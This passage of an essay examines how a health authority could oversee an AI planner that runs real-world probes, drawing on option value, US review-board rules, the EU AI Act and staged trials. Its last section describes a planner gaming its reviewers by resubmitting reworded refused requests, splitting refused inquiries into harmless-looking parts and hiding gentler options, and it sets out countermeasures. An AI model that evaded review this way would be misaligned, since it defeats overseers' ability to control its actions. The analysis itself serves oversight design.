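They add that the amount of development people need in order to learn matters. Freeman assumed that even a little would reveal everything. If one borehole is enough and carries a 5% risk to the spring, drilling it is worth 47, slightly more than waiting. If the planner needs ten, each with a separate 5% risk, the chance of ruining the spring rises to 40% and the value falls to about 26. Waiting for the survey is then much better, though drilling ten boreholes is still better than building without investigating first.

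### What the veto can still refuse

Arrow and Fisher's argument about leaving land undeveloped also applies to a veto, which is attractive because it preserves an option. If the board refuses the wells today, it can usually approve them next year, but if it approves them today, it can't undo them later.

A later veto lets the board choose only among the options that the inquiry has left open. Suppose the planner drills the borehole without asking, finds dirty water and ruins the spring. The board then vetoes the wells and avoids losing 80, but the region is still 60 worse off than if nobody had consulted the planner. The board also can no longer wait for the survey with the spring intact.

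An inquiry can also make vetoing a plan worse than approving it. Suppose instead that the borehole ruins the spring and shows that the groundwater is clean but so scarce that the wells would lose 20. The board would normally refuse, but the village now has no water, and unless the authority builds the wells, bringing water in by lorry would cost 50. A sensible board would therefore approve the plan. This can happen even if the planner didn't intend it and its report to the board was completely accurate.

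### When refusing to probe is irreversible too

One could object that doing nothing also closes off options. Patients may die of infections during the year the authority waits for the survey. Some information is also available only briefly. If nobody tests patients in the first week of an outbreak, nobody can find out later how it began.

Economists have found the same tension in environmental policy. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considers pollution that builds up over time. The risk of permanent damage is a reason to emit less now, but the risk of wasting money on equipment that proves unnecessary is a reason to invest less in preventing emissions. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that the best initial investment is smaller if people may be unable to cut it later and larger if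 they may be unable to increase it.

In the example, suppose there is a probability *q* that somebody else buys the land during the year of waiting, which would rule out the wells for good. Waiting is then worth 45(1 − *q*), and the borehole beats it if

*r* < 1/12 + ¾*q*

If *q* is 20%, the acceptable risk to the spring rises from about 8% to about 23%. When the risk to the spring is 20%, the borehole is worth 38 and waiting is worth 36.

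So the objection defeats any rule that forbids all probes. It also exposes a limit of the baselines that Krakovna and colleagues use, which deliberately leave out harm that would have happened without the agent. This omission stops an agent from interfering with everything around it. But patients who die while the planner waits then add nothing to its penalty, so the board has to count them when it decides what the programme is worth.

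The objection does not show that the planner may drill without the board's approval. A 20% risk of losing the land over a year is about 0.4% over a week, so taking a week to ask the board lowers the expected value by about 0.2. The planner's estimate of *q* also needs checking, because a planner biased toward drilling can justify it by exaggerating the urgency. The authority could ask the landowner whether he has another buyer, but the question might prompt him to look for one, so it is better to check public planning applications first.

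## Approving the inquiry before it begins

Any rule that requires people to approve a planner's probes in advance faces a difficulty, because running a probe may be the only way to learn what it would do. For example, a board deciding whether to approve a borehole needs to know what drilling might do to a village's spring, but it may be unable to find out without drilling.

### The regress

The argument has three premises.

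1. Reviewers should approve a probe only if they know its effects.
2. Some probes have effects that nobody can learn without running a probe of that kind.
3. The planner may not run any probe without approval.

Nobody knows the effects of the first probe of its kind because nobody has run one before, so the reviewers should refuse it. They should then refuse the second for the same reason, since the first never took place. A smaller test beforehand helps only if somebody already knows what that test will do. Otherwise it needs a still smaller test of its own. So the reviewers either never learn anything about probes of this kind or approve one without fully knowing its effects.

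Premise 1 is the weak point. Reviewers don't need an exact forecast if they know the worst that a probe could do. The conclusive pilot of the infection programme was worth 30 to the authority. If the total loss to everyone from the pilot can't exceed 5, reviewers can approve it without knowing whether the true loss is 0 or 5. The Trinity physicists relied on such a bound, and a hospital can often create one. For example, if the planner tests a disinfectant in an empty ward with the drains closed, the test can't poison a patient there, whatever the disinfectant does.

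Sometimes the bound on possible harm is too large to justify a pilot. For a virus that multiplies in a region's pipes, the only defensible bound may be the loss of the whole water supply. A bound also covers only the harms that somebody thought of. The calculation for the Trinity test ruled out igniting the atmosphere but did not cover fallout.

Thinking harder reduces this second problem but doesn't remove it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the search for scientific theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Unless the searcher visits every spot, there may be another mountain. Similarly, a probe that looks harmless may be disastrous under a theory nobody has considered. The regress therefore remains for some probes, though reviewers can still insist on starting where a mistake would do little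 harm.

### What the American rules would require

Federal rules in the United States (45 CFR 46) require an institutional review board to approve much research on people before it begins. Owens Community College describes such a board as an independent body that protects the rights and welfare of research subjects. The board has to check that researchers minimise the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. The rules tell the board not to consider the long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy, so its review covers the inquiry but not the resulting plan.

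The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) counts a living person as a human subject if a researcher obtains information through *intervention* or *interaction* with them, or obtains, uses or produces *identifiable private information* about them. Intervention includes physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and changes to a person's surroundings for research. Interaction includes communication and interpersonal contact, according to the same definitions in another title of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). The hospital planner's activities would fall into these categories roughly as follows.

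| What the planner does | Category |
|---|---|
| Reads daily infection totals | No human subject, since nobody is identifiable |
| Reads named patients' files | Identifiable private information |
| Asks a nurse how often she washes her hands | Interaction |
| Announces an inspection and records how each nurse reacts | Intervention |
| Gives patients a new treatment | Intervention |
| Asks a bed manager how staff assign rooms | Probably no human subject, since the answer is about the hospital |

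The trial of a new treatment would need a review board's approval and, usually, the patients' informed consent. The board could waive consent for reading the files if the risk was minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. Many interviews qualify for an exemption.

The rules have two gaps that matter for a planner. The first is that they apply only to research, which Auburn University's *45 CFR 46.102 Definitions* defines as systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". If the planner only wants a plan for one region, the authority could argue that its trial isn't research, even though patients would take the same treatment either way.

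The rules also protect only the people a researcher gathers information about, so in a groundwater survey they do not protect the villagers who drink from the spring. The rules did not cover two of the covert tests of institutions either, because ethics boards at Minnesota and Princeton concluded that the flawed Linux patches and the privacy emails were not research on human subjects.

### Article 60 of the EU's AI Act

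Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act covers real-world tests of high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. The developer must submit a testing plan to a national authority. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the plan describes the test's objectives and methods, where and when it will happen, who will take part, and how the developer will monitor it.

Informed consent is one of the main guarantees in the European Commission's *Recital 141*, which explains the purpose of the article. According to DATUREX's *Art. 61 AI Act*, participants must agree before the test begins, after receiving clear information about its aims, expected length and any inconvenience. The recital, in the copy published by SpringLex (2024), adds that people must be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions.

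The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the range of systems that developers may test but kept these conditions. Article 60, which used to cover only a list of sensitive uses, now also covers AI in certain products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states permit tests of AI in another group of products, including cars and aircraft. The new testing provisions apply from August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

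Article 60a adopts a list of conditions from Article 60, including consent, but leaves out the next one, which concerns reversing outputs. Perhaps the legislators omitted it because some outputs, such as braking by a car, can't be reversed.

A system that drafts an infection programme may not count as high-risk under the Act. If the authority's planner counted as high-risk because it also ranked emergency patients, its developer would need a testing plan, consent from the patients whose care it affected, and staff able to override it.

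Even then, the reversal condition applies only to the system's outputs, not to their consequences. If the planner recommends a shared ward for a patient, a doctor can ignore the recommendation or move her back the next morning, but moving her back won't cure an infection she caught overnight. Article 60 was also written for tests of AI systems, not for tests that a system runs on people, as the health authority's does. The planner's searches and interview questions are probably not "predictions, recommendations or decisions" at all.

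Consent also works poorly for some probes. A nurse who agrees to let the planner count how often she washes her hands will probably wash them more often. A patient can refuse a new disinfectant in the ward's taps only if the hospital offers her another ward or another water supply.

### Asking which side effects matter

A planner could ask reviewers which changes they would mind, instead of waiting for them to spot a problem. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that may change only those features of its surroundings that its user has explicitly permitted. In the paper's example, a person tells the robot to turn off a switch, and boxes, doors and a carpet lie between the robot and the switch. The robot works out which additional permissions would improve its plan and asks about those.

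If the planner can ask only one question, it chooses the one with the smallest worst-case *regret*, the most it could lose by not asking a different question. Suppose the hospital planner can run an inquiry worth 10 without changing anything. Permission to move patients between wards would raise the value to 30, and permission to change the cleaning times would raise it to 25.

- If the planner asks about moving patients, the worst case is that the board forbids it but would have allowed the new cleaning times. The regret is 25 − 10 = 15.
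- If it asks about cleaning times, the worst case is that the board forbids them but would have allowed the moves. The regret is 30 − 10 = 20.

The planner therefore asks the board whether it may move patients. If the board refuses, the planner also leaves the cleaning times unchanged, because it has no permission to change them.

The robot never changes a forbidden feature as long as its model correctly predicts what its actions will do. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that it starts with at least one safe plan. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drops that assumption and tries to minimize the average number of questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists. The notes for a talk in the University of Cambridge's *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects* list further limits of the 2018 method: it works only when the world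 divides into discrete features, the amount of human feedback it needs probably scales badly, and it misses some kinds of side effect.

For the hospital planner, the assumption about the model is the hardest to satisfy. If nobody has listed "rumours among staff" as a feature, the planner will never ask whether it may start a rumour. And when it plans a probe because its model of the ward is poor, it has to predict the probe's side effects with that same model.

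The planner should also ask the board rather than the ward, because asking a ward manager whether it may announce an inspection effectively announces one.

### Separating prediction from experiment

Bengio and colleagues would go further and not let the AI run experiments. Their *Scientist AI* is a research plan for a system that explains data and answers questions but has no goals in the world. It would contribute to science as part of a cycle.

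1. The system forms competing theories from existing data and gives each a probability.
2. It proposes experiments, favouring those whose results would do most to tell the theories apart.
3. A second use of the system, as a *guardrail*, estimates how likely each experiment is to cause harm and rejects those above a threshold.
4. People carry out or simulate the remaining experiments and add the results to the data.

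Suppose a hospital ward's infections are equally likely to come from its taps or from visitors. Swabbing a tap gives the right answer 90% of the time, which provides about 0.53 bits of information out of a possible 1. Closing the taps for a month gives the right answer 99% of the time and provides about 0.92 bits. A system that chose tests only by how much information they provide would close the taps. If the guardrail estimates a 3% risk of serious harm from the closure and the threshold is 1%, it rejects the closure and people take swabs instead. Four swabs from different taps provide about as much information as the closure if their errors are independent.

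Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to reject an action if it would be harmful under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and to use a stricter threshold when the estimate of harm is itself uncertain. They argue that, with more computing power, the system's probabilities would approach the correct ones for the data it has. But a real system would have to stop training before they fully converged, so it could still miss the theory in which closing the taps is deadly. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least won't overlook a danger already in the literature.

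The 2026 proof in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is of limited help with experiments because it does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, and people run experiments to get data they lack.

The separation also has a drawback. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risks of goal-directed systems could return if people ask the Scientist AI for plans of action, and a health authority wants such a plan. The authority could use the Scientist AI only for the inquiry and have people, or another system, write the programme.

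### From records to a wider trial

Suppose the planner wants to know whether a new disinfectant for hospital taps would prevent infections. The board could approve the inquiry one stage at a time.

| Stage | What happens | What the board must see before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data | The planner reads infection records and published trials | The question is still open, and its answer could change the plan |
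| Simulation | The planner models how much disinfectant would reach patients | Even on pessimistic assumptions, the dose stays below levels known to be harmful |
| Contained trial | Staff treat spare pipes, then the taps of an empty ward | The disinfectant kills the bacteria, breaks down as predicted and stays in the ward |
| Small trial with consent | 100 patients use treated taps | No serious harm, and staff can switch back within a day |
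| Wider trial | More patients, in steps | A benefit large enough to justify adoption, and no rare harm that outweighs it |

The planner can gather the evidence, but somebody else has to check it. At the simulation stage, for example, a toxicologist would check whether the assumptions really are pessimistic.

The regress returns when testing moves from the empty ward to the first patients, because no earlier stage can show how patients will respond, including whether any will have an allergic reaction. The board can only limit how many patients are exposed and make sure that a doctor is watching them.

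A simple rule can set the size of later steps. If *n* patients go through a trial without serious harm, the board can be 95% confident that the rate of such harm is below about 3/*n*. After 100 patients, the rate could still be 3%, so a next step with 1,000 patients might harm 30. If the board will accept at most three harmed patients on this pessimistic estimate, the next step can include only as many patients as have taken part so far. The total can double each time, so getting from 100 patients to 3,200 takes five more steps, or ten months if each step takes two.

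### A thousand small risks

Approving probes one at a time hides their combined risk. Suppose a planner submits 1,000 independent probes, each with a 0.1% chance of irreversible harm. A reviewer could reasonably approve any one of them. But the chance that at least one causes irreversible harm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The board could instead set a risk limit for the whole inquiry, say 1%, and subtract the risk of each probe it approves. The chance of at least one harm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so this works whether or not the probes are independent.

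Dependence between probes still affects how bad the outcome can get. If all 1,000 probes rely on the same belief about the disinfectant, the chance of any harm may be only 0.1%, but if that belief is wrong, all of them do harm at once. The expected number of harmful probes is one, the same as if the probes were independent.

With a limit of 1%, each of the 1,000 probes gets an allowance of 0.001%. Showing by trial that a probe is that safe would take about 300,000 harmless repetitions, which nobody could carry out. The evidence would have to come from physical bounds, such as a closed drain, and a probe without such a bound would use up the allowance of many others. The limit is meant to reduce the number of probes, and the board would probably approve far fewer than 1,000.

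### Tired reviewers and slow approvals

At ten minutes each, 1,000 requests take about 167 hours, or a month of one reviewer's working time. Suppose ten of them are dangerous. A reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous requests will miss one every two months on average. If rushing lowers that to 70%, she will miss three a month. Under the AI Act, a testing plan counts as approved if the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, unless national law rules that out, so an overworked authority could approve a plan that nobody had read.

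The health authority can reduce the reviewers' workload by approving narrow classes of inquiry in advance, such as downloading files that hospitals have published, and checking a random sample afterwards. It can also test the reviewers by mixing in a few requests it knows are dangerous and counting how many they catch. The reviewers should agree to this beforehand, as office staff do with fake phishing emails. Knowing about the planted requests may make them more careful, which is desirable here.

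Delay is harder to fix. Suppose there is an even chance that the disinfectant would prevent two deaths a month, so that each month of waiting leads to one more death on average. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that introducing it everywhere would kill 50 patients, and that a review would catch this danger 80% of the time. The review then saves 0.05 × 50 × 0.8 = 2 lives on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than two months. Ten months of step-by-step trials would do more harm than good. If the disinfectant could kill 500 patients instead, the review would save 20 lives on average, and even ten months would be justified. The board should therefore base the length of a review on how bad the worst case is, because a single procedure would be too slow for some probes and too quick for others.

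The American rules have held up work on hospital infections before. In a project led from Johns Hopkins University, intensive care units in Michigan adopted a five-step checklist of precautions that doctors already knew they should take when inserting catheters into large veins. Within three months, the median rate of bloodstream infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero, though there was no randomised comparison group, so other causes may have contributed. In late 2007, the federal office that enforces the rules found that the university had wrongly exempted the project from review, and the researchers stopped collecting data. The office announced in February 2008 that hospitals could go on using the checklist as ordinary care. It added that the study would probably have qualified for a quick review, with no need for patients' consent.

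### A planner that chooses the questions

Reviewers see only the requests that a planner submits. A planner that knows three ways to find out how infections spread through a ward can submit the most informative one and leave out the two that would disrupt the ward less. It could also divide an inquiry that reviewers would refuse into ten requests that each look harmless. This can happen even if nobody built the planner to deceive, because a system that learns which requests get approved may write more of that kind.

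The crudest way for a planner to get a dangerous request approved is to reword and resubmit it after each refusal. If reviewers wrongly approve such requests 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The authority can prevent this by treating every version as the same request and sending it back to the reviewers who first refused it.

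It is harder to detect when a planner leaves out gentler options. The board could require each request to list the alternatives the planner considered and its reasons for rejecting them, and could check some of these lists against the planner's logs. The Scientist AI's way of proposing experiments might also help, because it draws them at random, favoring the more informative ones, and so would give reviewers a range to compare. But the machine still generates that range, and a reviewer who knows less than the planner, like the mentor whom an exploring agent consults, can judge a proposal without being able to think of a better one.

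The board therefore also needs someone to look for other ways to answer the question before it reads the planner's proposal. For the taps, that could be an infection-control nurse, who may know that the hospital's engineers already swab them every month and keep the results in a drawer.
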